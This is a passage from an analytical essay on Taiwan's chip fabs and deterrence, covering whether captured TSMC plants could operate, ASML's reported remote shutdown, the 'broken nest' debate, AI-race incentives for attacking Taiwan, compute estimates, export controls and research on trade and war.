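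McKinney and Harris designed their plan to work without American forces, so a lower q matters less to it. But if q were zero, the left side would be 100 − 60 = 40, and sanctions, guerrilla war and the plan's other punishments would have to lower it by at least another 40.

### Whether captured fabs could run

Threatening to destroy the fabs adds little if they would stop working under Chinese control anyway. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks argues that they would, because the United States could forbid its companies to supply a TSMC controlled by China. Three of those companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machines that deposit very thin films of material or detect tiny defects. Sacks thinks the fabs could not even maintain their existing equipment without American help. They would also need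 Japanese chemicals and Western design software.

EUV machines need especially frequent attention. ASML's *Customer support* says the company employs about 10,000 people to keep its machines running around the clock in customers' fabs. Even with that help, EUV machines were available only about 75% of the time in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, partly because ASML was still installing updates. A newer model cut the time needed to fix a faulty mirror from 48 hours to 8 to 10 hours, but fabs still needed someone to supply the mirror.

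People familiar with the machines told Bloomberg in 2024 that the equipment quickly stops working without ASML's spare parts, but the report gave no specific time. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself. Its engineers could probably keep some machines running for a while with parts taken from others, if they stayed in Taiwan and were willing to help. Some engineers might instead damage equipment. Yadav and Reason note that photomask production is easy to sabotage subtly, and consider sabotage more credible than demolition.

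McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would in time find a "good enough" solution, as they did with older machines. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without EUV. It uses deep ultraviolet machines, which print with a longer wavelength, and exposes the same layer several times. This method is slow and produces more defective chips, but many foreign observers had not expected it to work.

The evidence since then is mixed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence for it has become public. Six months earlier, Reuters had reported that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that owning a machine could teach Chinese engineers a good deal about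 its components, but much less about how to make thousands of processes work together or keep the machine running at a competitive speed. This argument mainly concerns copying a smuggled machine, whereas an invader of Taiwan would have many machines and perhaps some of the people who operate them.

A dispute over older machines raises the same question in peacetime. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its supporters assume that withdrawing service would hurt Chinese fabs. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, expects that it would help them. The engineer writes that about 350 of ASML's immersion scanners, its most advanced deep ultraviolet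 machines, are operating in China, and that if ASML had to abandon them, a Shanghai toolmaker could service them, take them apart and collect operating data that ASML now keeps to itself.

This supports McKinney's view that engineers adapt when they have no alternative. But the same engineer says China will not develop advanced lithography quickly without such access, and EUV machines are much harder to maintain than immersion scanners.

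Production in captured fabs would probably fall sharply within months, so K is close to zero for a leader who wants chips soon. It is much harder to say whether production could recover over five or ten years. Even fabs stuck at 3 nm could make more advanced chips than SMIC can with its older machines, so K may be well above zero for a leader who thinks in decades. McKinney's case for destroying the fabs depends on the value of K over that longer period.

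### The remote shutdown of ASML's machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the report, American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML then assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely, through the access it uses for servicing and updates. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

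All of this came from anonymous sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The report did not say whether a shutdown would do permanent damage, how long engineers would need to reverse it, or who would have the authority to order it. It described the capability only for EUV machines, so TSMC's many older lithography machines might still work.

Some later accounts go further than Bloomberg's report. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* implies in its title that the machines would destroy themselves, but Bloomberg described a shutoff. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg said only that the government had simulated an invasion.

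McKinney welcomed the news as a "soft kill" version of the broken nest. A remote command could stop all the machines at almost the same time, with less risk of an accident than explosives. McKinney also thinks the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. Neither would be wrecking its own country's main industry, although ASML would be disabling its biggest EUV customer's machines.

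But China could try to block the command. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Taiwan suspects that Chinese ships cut both cables to its outlying Matsu islands in 2023. McKinney expected China to cut cables and jam signals before an invasion, and thought the satellite service Taiwan was then arranging would be too easy to jam. Machines that stopped unless they regularly received a signal would avoid this problem, but then an ordinary cable fault could halt the world's supply of advanced chips. Bloomberg's report did not suggest that ASML's machines work this way.

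A software lock is also less certain than demolition to keep a factory out of use. If Chinese engineers could learn to maintain an EUV machine without ASML, they might also learn to restart one that had been locked. The lock would be most useful in the first months, but a lack of spare parts would probably stop the machines then anyway.

### Objections to the broken nest

Taiwan's government rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of its National Security Bureau, said in October 2022 that there was no need, because TSMC could not make advanced chips for China without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. In 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the possibility that the United States might bomb TSMC's plants if China invaded, and Taiwan's defence minister replied that Taiwan would not allow it.

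McKinney thinks statements like Chen's work "almost as invitations to take TSMC", because they let China hope that it could eventually run the fabs. Each public refusal also lowers p in the decision rule, China's estimate of the chance that Taiwan would carry out the threat.

Sacks also doubts that even a credible threat would deter China, because China's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with chips. McKinney answers that some people in China count the fabs among the benefits of an invasion. In June 2022, for example, the economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC. One economist's speech shows that the idea circulates in China, but it does not show that Xi Jinping gives the idea any weight.

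Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected in *Parameters* that losing the fabs would add little to the enormous economic damage China would suffer in any war over Taiwan. Roger Cliff of the Army War College agreed. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast on the debate, Cliff (2022) said China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, most of which a war would probably stop. He still saw some value in the proposal, because anything that adds to China's losses from an attack helps to deter one, but he would not rely on punishment alone. This seems fair if China's leaders expect to gain almost nothing from the fabs. If they expect a large gain, removing it matters more than Chan and Cliff allow.

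Other critics worry about the harm to Taiwan. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan's forces would need advanced chips for their own missiles, and that an embargo on chip sales to China would be more effective than demolition. In reply to earlier criticism, McKinney and Harris had argued that refusing even to consider economic self-harm would signal "a dangerous unwillingness to take risks". The article counters that being costly does not by itself make a signal effective.

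Michèle Flournoy, a former American under secretary of defence, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have done huge damage, and that Flournoy's argument implied buying advanced chips from occupied Taiwan. Two other analysts warned that destroying the fabs would lock in the worst outcome, and McKinney answered that this was "exactly the point". These replies are a better defence of threatening to destroy the fabs than of actually doing so. Once China has invaded, deterrence has failed, and the remaining reason to destroy the fabs is to prevent China from taking them.

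The proposal has also done political harm in Taiwan. From February 2023, Chinese state media spread the story of an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase the next month. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, had given them more material by comparing the destruction of the fabs to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940. Sacks thinks such talk makes Taiwanese people trust the United States less and weakens their will to resist. McKinney blames a disinformation campaign that almost always left out that China would have to invade first. McKinney may well be right, but the campaign could still have done the damage Sacks describes.

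The Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* proposes using the company as a "silicon dagger" against Chinese pressure short of war, such as the swarms of fishing boats and dredgers around Matsu. Taiwan could slow chip exports to China, or delay TSMC's $2.8 billion expansion of a fab in Nanjing, without admitting why. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to demolish the factories because Taiwan could carry it out in small steps and reverse them. But it would push China to replace Taiwanese chips sooner, which would leave China with less to lose from a war.

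### Taking TSMC without an invasion

The broken nest is a response to an invasion, but China might try to gain control of TSMC without one. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario in which China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan from May 2027 and orders ships to stop for inspection at Chinese ports or off the Chinese coast. Insurers warn shipping companies away, and food and fuel run low in Taiwan. China lets supplies for the fabs through, but TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. In August, China's state chip fund and SMIC offer to buy 51% of the company. Beijing will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and Taipei accept, but the exercises may go on for months if they refuse.

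At the lower price, a 51% stake in TSMC would cost about $153 billion, down from $357 billion before the exercises. The fabs would be undamaged and their staff still in place, and without a landing, nothing would have triggered an automatic mechanism to destroy them. The United States would have to decide whether to fire first at ships that were officially only carrying out inspections.

Foreign suppliers might also keep working with TSMC. Sacks and Chen Ming-tong assume that the United States and its allies would cut off a TSMC under Chinese control, but Collins and Erickson think many of these countries would be unwilling to, because their economies would need its chips. They point to the West's reluctance to restrict Russian oil sales after the invasion of Ukraine, and judge TSMC several times more important to American businesses and consumers than Russian oil. If they are right, K could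 be much larger after a forced sale than after an invasion. But a forced sale would not give China political control of Taiwan, so China would still lack most of V.

Collins and Erickson call their scenario unlikely but dangerous, and suggest several defences. Taiwan's government could hold a "golden share", which would let it veto any takeover. In 2015 a Chinese state-backed company, Tsinghua Unigroup, tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms, but none of the deals went through after Taipei began a security review. Under blockade, however, a government whose people were running out of food might decide not to use its veto. American authorities could also try to cancel a forced sale, since American investors own a large part of TSMC.

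Even a completed purchase might not give China full control. Collins and Erickson note that forcing people to do difficult work well is harder than stopping them from doing something. TSMC's engineers could refuse to work for a Chinese owner, quietly damage machines, or take less care, and a small drop in precision could ruin much of the fabs' output.

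## Whether AI makes Taiwan's factories a target

Some analysts think the contest over AI could give China a motive to deprive the United States of AI chips. The dependence on Taiwan's fabs that is supposed to protect the island would then become a reason to attack it. China would not need the fabs to survive the war, and Taiwan would further China's aim if it carried out the "broken nest" threat to destroy them.

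### The argument for an attack

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) begins with the belief among many American policymakers that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, may arrive within a few years and give its first owner a decisive advantage. The United States has a narrow lead in AI, largely because its companies have better chips, and nearly all of those chips come from Taiwan. American export controls keep most of them out of China. Stopping production in Taiwan would therefore slow American AI more than Chinese AI.

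If China's leaders believed that the United States was close to an AI breakthrough and that their own industry could not keep up, they might try to slow American progress, as Washington has tried to slow China's. A war over Taiwan could then serve two aims, unification and a more even contest in AI. A later war would slow American progress less, because new plants in the United States will eventually make the loss of Taiwan's less damaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, so an attack would do the most harm in the few years before then.

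The same comparison appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect an invasion to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and think it could turn the West's lead in chips into a decisive Chinese advantage. They note that China invests as much in its chip industry every year as the entire US CHIPS Act provides.

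Hendrycks and colleagues use this as a reason to build fabs in the West and do not predict that China would invade for the sake of AI. But elsewhere in the paper they explain why a state might attack to stop a rival's progress. A country that alone had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might be able to overpower every other country, so its rivals would be tempted to act first. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that governments consider preventive attacks but can decide to live with the threat instead.

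### What the AI race changes in China's decision

In the decision rule, V + K − L − qW > S, the left side is the value of attacking and S is the value of waiting. In the base example, attacking is worth −10 and waiting is worth 0, so China waits. If its leaders expect to fall far behind in AI by waiting, S might drop to −15, and attacking would become the better choice.

This comparison assumes that a war would remove everything China fears from waiting. Suppose it removed only a share f of the 15 points. China would still suffer the rest after attacking, and the left side would be

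−10 − 15 × (1 − f)

This is greater than −15 only if f is above two-thirds. A war that only delayed American AI by a year or two might not be worth it, even to leaders who were very worried about AI.

The AI race could also make American intervention more likely. *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), a Wall Street Journal opinion article, argues that a country trying to win the race cannot let its main rival control the industry it depends on. If this view raised q from 0.5 to 0.55, the left side would fall to 100 − 60 − 55 = −15, and the advantage of attacking would disappear. The race therefore both encourages and discourages an attack, and the size of each effect depends on how far behind China is, how much it still needs Taiwan, and how much an attack would slow the United States.

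### Who has the computing power

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators (a model from 2022) that could do the same work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies own a smaller share of the leading chips, just over 5% by computing power at the end of 2025 and falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

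Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate implies a total of about 2 million, or 12% of Stanford's world figure. That fits reasonably well with the customs data. The United States probably has about seven times as much computing power as China.

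China's data centres are also smaller. A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao reports a general belief that the American lead is a matter of months, and that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, seemed to narrow it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) warns against judging the race by models alone, because total computing power will strongly affect how much each economy gains from AI. If China's leaders look mainly at models,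 they have little reason to think they are losing, and S may be close to zero, but waiting seems more dangerous if they look at computing power.

### China's own AI chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of its newest ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The table gives Epoch AI's main estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
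|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a current top chip (trillion low-precision operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Transistors per square millimetre on the newest process | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little of it at the start of 2026, so Huawei designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to use slower memory that CXMT could supply in quantity. Huawei also relies on a stockpile of Samsung memory and on smuggled supplies. If it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times China's domestic supply that year, the figure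 would rise to only about 11%.

The second limit is lithography. SMIC still makes chips without EUV, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-built advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip made on a much newer TSMC process.

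Huawei has also depended on Taiwan despite the export controls. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. RAND calls the way these processors reached China a "massive failure" of the controls and blames poor checks by TSMC. Huawei built up a stock of the processors, which Epoch AI assumes in its model will run out in 2026. As China's AI chip industry loses this Taiwanese supply, it will depend more on SMIC.

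These figures support the premise that China is far behind in computing power and has little prospect of catching up by 2030 through its own production. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that the United States would be especially vulnerable if China ended its dependence on Taiwan's chips first. China is becoming less dependent on Taiwan for AI chips, but mainly by making do with fewer and weaker ones.

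### What China still needs from Taiwan

Taiwan supplies about a third of China's imported chips, and AI accelerators are a small part of that supply. Besides TSMC's advanced processors, Taiwan makes many older kinds of chips. UMC and PSMC, two other Taiwanese foundries, supply chips for cars, industrial equipment and consumer goods, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Export controls on AI accelerators do not restrict most of this trade.

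In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in the chip supply as America's. Its researcher Daniel Carey modelled the loss of Taiwan's output. He traced chips into the products that contain them using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. China assembles a large share of the world's electronics, so a shortage of ordinary chips would stop many of its factories.

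So losing Taiwan's chips would probably hurt America more than China in AI, but not in the economy as a whole. An attack would make sense on these grounds only if China's leaders valued their position in AI highly enough to accept the larger loss elsewhere. People who believe that AI will soon decide the balance of power might accept that trade, but it would be a very poor one for anyone who sees AI as one important industry among many.

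China may reduce its dependence further by choice. Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. She argues that a government planning to seize TSMC's capacity would not be cutting off its own AI industry's access to it. This is a good argument against the idea that China wants to capture the fabs, but it does not count against a plan to deprive the United States of them, because China would have less to lose if the fabs were destroyed after it had stopped using TSMC.

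### How export controls affect the shield

Export controls reduce L, because they keep Taiwanese chips out of China. They also widen the American lead, which may make waiting look worse to China and so lower S. Both changes make an attack more attractive. In the example with S = −15, if L fell from 60 to 55, a war would be worthwhile for China if it removed a third of the AI loss China fears, rather than two-thirds.

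The United States has changed its policy on these controls several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July it agreed to allow sales again, but Nvidia sold no H20s in China that quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and in 2026 Washington approved around ten Chinese buyers.

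Three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 has the same processor design as the H100 but more memory, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at its 2026 rate.

Such sales would narrow the gap, which should make China's leaders less desperate. They would add less to China's dependence than it first seems, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working if a war stopped future deliveries, and a large stockpile could even help China get through a war. The sales deter an attack mainly if China expects to need newer chips every year and expects Washington to keep selling them. After so many reversals, Beijing has little reason to expect the sales to continue.

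Chinese companies could generally rent American chips in data centres outside China until November 2026, when Washington tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for the chips in any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for foundries to accept orders for advanced chips from designers that Washington has not approved. The rental business gave Chinese AI companies a stake in Taiwan's output even when no chips entered China, and strict enforcement would remove much of that stake.

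Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, Washington enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
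|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the AI argument is right, the most dangerous outcome for Taiwan is a 17-fold gap. China would be far behind, with no legal way to get better chips, and little of its AI industry would still depend on Taiwan. Rhodium Group itself thinks something between the two policies is more likely.

Supporters of tight controls could answer that the lead is worth the risk. Rhodium's researchers trace this disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI models. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls fear that the first country to have AI systems that build their successors without human help would gain a lasting lead. If they are right, even a few months' advantage matters. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has described the process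 as another ordinary step in AI development. Expecting a lasting lead makes the controls seem most urgent to Washington, but the same expectation would make Beijing most afraid of an American lead.

### How much an attack would slow American AI

The loss of new chips would hurt quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total in use grows at the same rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and two years would leave it with 16%. This is an extreme case, since some production elsewhere would continue. But American-made wafers would not help much at first, because they still go to Taiwan for packaging.

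The chips already in American data centres would keep running, however. China would have to match them with its own production, and it is far from doing so. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need 26 years to produce as much computing power as Nvidia ships in 2026. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would still need about four years. In that time the United States could train better models on its existing chips and build fabs outside Taiwan.

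After an attack, the government or the market could also shift computing power from other users to American AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers use only part of the world's supply. There will be less to shift if they come to use most of it, which may happen within a few years, according to the same article.

How useful an attack would be to China depends on how soon the United States might make a decisive AI breakthrough. If the breakthrough is only a year or two away, the chips for it may already be in place, and bombing the fabs would come too late. A war would do more to prevent a breakthrough ten years away, but China would also have more time to catch up peacefully. An attack would be most useful in the years between, when American progress still depends on chips that TSMC has yet to make. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry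 about those years, but no one can reliably identify them in advance.

War would damage China's AI industry as well. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum essay, argues that everyone would lose Taiwan's output, but Chinese chip production would suffer less because enemies would struggle to stop it without bombing Chinese fabs. This may underestimate how much Chinese chip production depends on foreign suppliers. ASML still services hundreds of machines in China, and Huawei uses foreign memory, legally or not. A blockade or sanctions would put both at risk. China would probably still have more new AI chips after the first years of a war than its enemies expected, but that may not be enough to overtake them.

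China could also slow American AI through sabotage, which carries some risk of war but much less than an invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues list spying, insiders who tamper with chip factories or training data, and cyberattacks on data centres and power plants as options. They think sabotage would be easy enough that missile strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary. If sabotage halved the AI loss that China feared from waiting, S would rise from −15 to −7.5, and an attack on Taiwan worth −10 would no longer be the better choice.

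### What is known about Beijing's thinking

There is little public evidence that China's leaders reason this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that politics will matter most in any decision about Taiwan, and that it is debatable whether Xi thinks artificial general intelligence is near. They also suggest that Beijing may regard American expectations as hype. China has focused much of its AI effort on uses in factories, robots and weapons, and its researchers are trying alternatives to the large language models that American companies have bet on.

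Xi Jinping has ordered the army to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, a Communist Party congress follows late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Having these events so close together could make those years tense, but it does not show that AI influenced any of the plans.

Huawei executives have given different accounts of how much the chip shortage hurts. In 2024 the head of the company's cloud business said "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power". A year later another executive said Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, as Geopolitechs reported. Huawei has commercial and political reasons to make either claim, so neither reliably shows what Xi is told.

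China's conduct on chips is somewhat better evidence. A government that expected computing power to decide its survival within a few years would probably buy every H200 it could get. Beijing has instead tried to do without American chips to build up its own industry, and is considering closing off access to foreign foundries as well. This looks like preparation for a long contest. It could also be preparation for a war that would cut off those supplies anyway, but China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since well before the AI race began.

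### The case for stability

Hsiao draws the opposite policy conclusion from the same American dependence. She thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. She recommends that Washington use its reliance on Taiwan to make a business case for stability to both Americans and China.

The case for protecting Taiwan is easy to make to Americans. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system depends on 150 suppliers and other partners in Taiwan, AMD's competing Helios system uses several Taiwanese firms, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip, Jalapeño. Hsiao doubts that factories in the United States can make enough difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage. David Feith, a former White House official, similarly dismissed rumours that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months, and expects it to rely on the island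 for many years (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). If American voters and companies accept this, a promise to protect Taiwan becomes more believable, and q rises.

The same message could backfire in Beijing, because telling China that American AI would collapse without Taiwan also shows it how much damage an attack could do. American officials would do better to stress what China itself would lose, including the ordinary chips its factories depend on. They could strengthen that case by letting China keep buying some Taiwanese chips, though each sale would also reduce the American lead.

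## Evidence from other wars and trade disputes

The silicon shield is a special case of the old idea that countries that trade with each other have more to lose from fighting. Political scientists call the trade that a war would destroy the war's opportunity cost. The idea has held up fairly well on average across many countries since the 1960s. But trade failed, for different reasons, to prevent several wars that resemble a possible war over Taiwan.

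### Whether trade prevents war

Governments that get on well also trade more, so a correlation between trade and peace is weak evidence that trade prevents conflict. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* avoids this problem by studying improvements in air transport relative to shipping, which raised trade more between some pairs of countries than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. Between 1962 and 2014, the extra trade made conflicts rarer and less intense.

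Results for an earlier period were less encouraging. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) examined pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, a period with 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. Close trading partners had more disputes than other pairs, and trade made little difference to whether they went to war. Fourteen wars are too few to rule out a modest effect, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers.

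Neither result explains why leaders would choose a war that leaves both countries poorer. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, offer an explanation based on bargaining. They define a country's opportunity cost of war as

log C(peace) − log C(war)

where C is what its people consume. If war cut consumption by a tenth, the cost would be log(100/90), or about 0.105. Each leader also has private reasons to find war more or less painful, which the other side cannot see. In negotiations, the leader who reports the higher cost makes a concession to keep the peace, so both have a reason to pretend that war would hardly hurt. If both exaggerate too much, the talks fail and they fight, although a deal would have suited them better.

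In this model, peace is more likely when the two countries' combined losses from a war would be higher, but the country with more to lose makes concessions to keep the peace. Mayer and colleagues estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption. By 2015 these had disappeared, because the United States had come to depend much more on Chinese goods. American tariffs would restore some bargaining power but make war more likely. If the initial risk of war is low, they estimate that the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 8%, compared with 13% if Washington ignored that risk.

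The model treats all other countries as neutral, so it does not capture Taiwan's position as the territory in dispute. But it points to a problem with the intervention argument. If China's leaders know that losing Taiwan's chips would be disastrous for the United States, they might expect Washington to offer concessions over Taiwan to avoid a war instead of sending its navy.

*Investing in the Peace* is more sceptical, arguing that opportunity costs may occasionally deter minor contests but usually fail to prevent military disputes. In its account, economic ties help mainly by giving governments a way to show resolve without fighting. A government that keeps making a threat while foreign investors flee is probably serious, and its rival can back down before fighting starts. The article finds that investment ties contribute to peace separately from trade.

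In *When Trade Leads to War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland (2022) argues that a country that depends on trade will be cautious as long as its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect a rival to cut it off, they may fight before the loss weakens their country. In the decision rule's worked example, chips accounted for 20 of the 60 points China would lose from a war. If China expected to lose those chips in peacetime too, the value of waiting would fall from 0 to −20, and an attack worth −10 would become the better choice.

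Copeland therefore advised Washington in August 2022 to assure Beijing that it would keep getting Taiwanese chips. Two months later the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China did not attack, which counts somewhat against the theory. But the ban still allowed most of the chip trade, and Copeland was worried about a loss severe enough to put China into long-term decline. If a chip embargo could provoke a war, it would have to be more severe than the ban on advanced AI chips.

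### Supply chains and the gains from conquest

Trade can also discourage war by making conquest less profitable. Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has argued that this happens when companies spread production across many countries, because an invader who takes a factory gets only one stage of the process. The subtitle of *The Trade Truce?* (Brooks 2024) indicates that economic ties promote peace only under some conditions.

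The kind of goods traded also matters. Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, points out that most studies count finished goods, which show how much a country's consumers depend on imports. To see how much its producers depend on them, studies would need to count trade in parts and materials. Losing a supplier of shirts is a minor problem, but the chip shortage that began during the COVID-19 pandemic affected 169 industries.

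In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), Pham and Scholten tested whether this difference affects war by comparing international crises to see which ones escalated. A value chain is the series of steps, often in several countries, that turns raw materials into a finished product. Their work differs from earlier studies in measuring how far traded goods depend on inputs from abroad, a measure they introduced in a 2023 conference version with the same title. Crude oil needs few foreign inputs once the wells are running, while an advanced chip needs many.

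They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Ide and Mello report in *QCA in International Relations* that researchers in the field use it most often to study a few subjects, including peace and conflict. The researcher codes every case for each condition, groups the cases that have the same combination, and checks how often the outcome occurred in each group. The table shows how this works with 40 made-up crises.

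| Supply-chain trade | Other trade | Crises | Did not escalate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| High | Low | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Low | High | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Low | Low | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Suppose the researcher keeps combinations in which at least 80% of crises did not escalate. The top two rows pass. Both have high supply-chain trade, but only one has high other trade, so the researcher drops other trade and is left with "high supply-chain trade". This condition is 87% consistent, because 13 of the 15 crises that had it did not escalate. It covers 54% of the cases of restraint (13 of 24). The researcher then has to explain escalation separately, since its causes may not be the opposite of the causes of restraint.

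Pham and Scholten conclude that trade through complex supply chains generally promotes peace. They argue that it should deter escalation much more strongly than other trade, because a conqueror cannot capture inputs that come from elsewhere.

The method has weaknesses that matter for Taiwan. Its results can depend on a few cases. In the made-up table, if one more crisis in the second row had escalated, that row would fall to 60% and drop out, and the result would change to "high supply-chain trade with high other trade". Countries with complex supply chains also tend to be rich, and many are allies, so they have other reasons for restraint. A study of crises also leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises, so it could understate how much trade helps prevent conflict.

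The bigger difficulty is that Taiwan has no close precedent, since no other territory has both produced most of the world's supply of something so hard to replace and been claimed by a nuclear power as its own. An average over many crises is therefore a poor guide to how much economic loss China would accept for Taiwan.

Pham and Scholten apply their findings to Taiwan by describing a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. The shields include TSMC, ASML, German optics makers, American design-software firms and Japanese chemical suppliers. Because each needs the others, they think TSMC alone would not deter an invasion. By the same reasoning, the value of a country's exports is a poor guide to its safety. They consider a country that sells $10 billion of ordinary steel far more vulnerable than one that sells $1 billion of irreplaceable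 lithography optics.

If every input to chipmaking is essential, one supplier can stop production by refusing to sell, even if all the others would rather keep selling. But this is mostly a reason China would gain little from capturing the fabs. It doesn't reduce Taiwan's political value, and a government that wants the island for other reasons could accept fabs that don't work.

### Cotton in 1861 and Kuwait in 1990

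Two historical cases bear on the argument that the United States would fight to protect its chip supply. The American Civil War is the less encouraging one. In 1861 the Confederacy, the slave states that had left the Union, grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton. Its leaders believed that Britain and France would have to intervene to keep their mills running, and held back cotton exports to make them act sooner.

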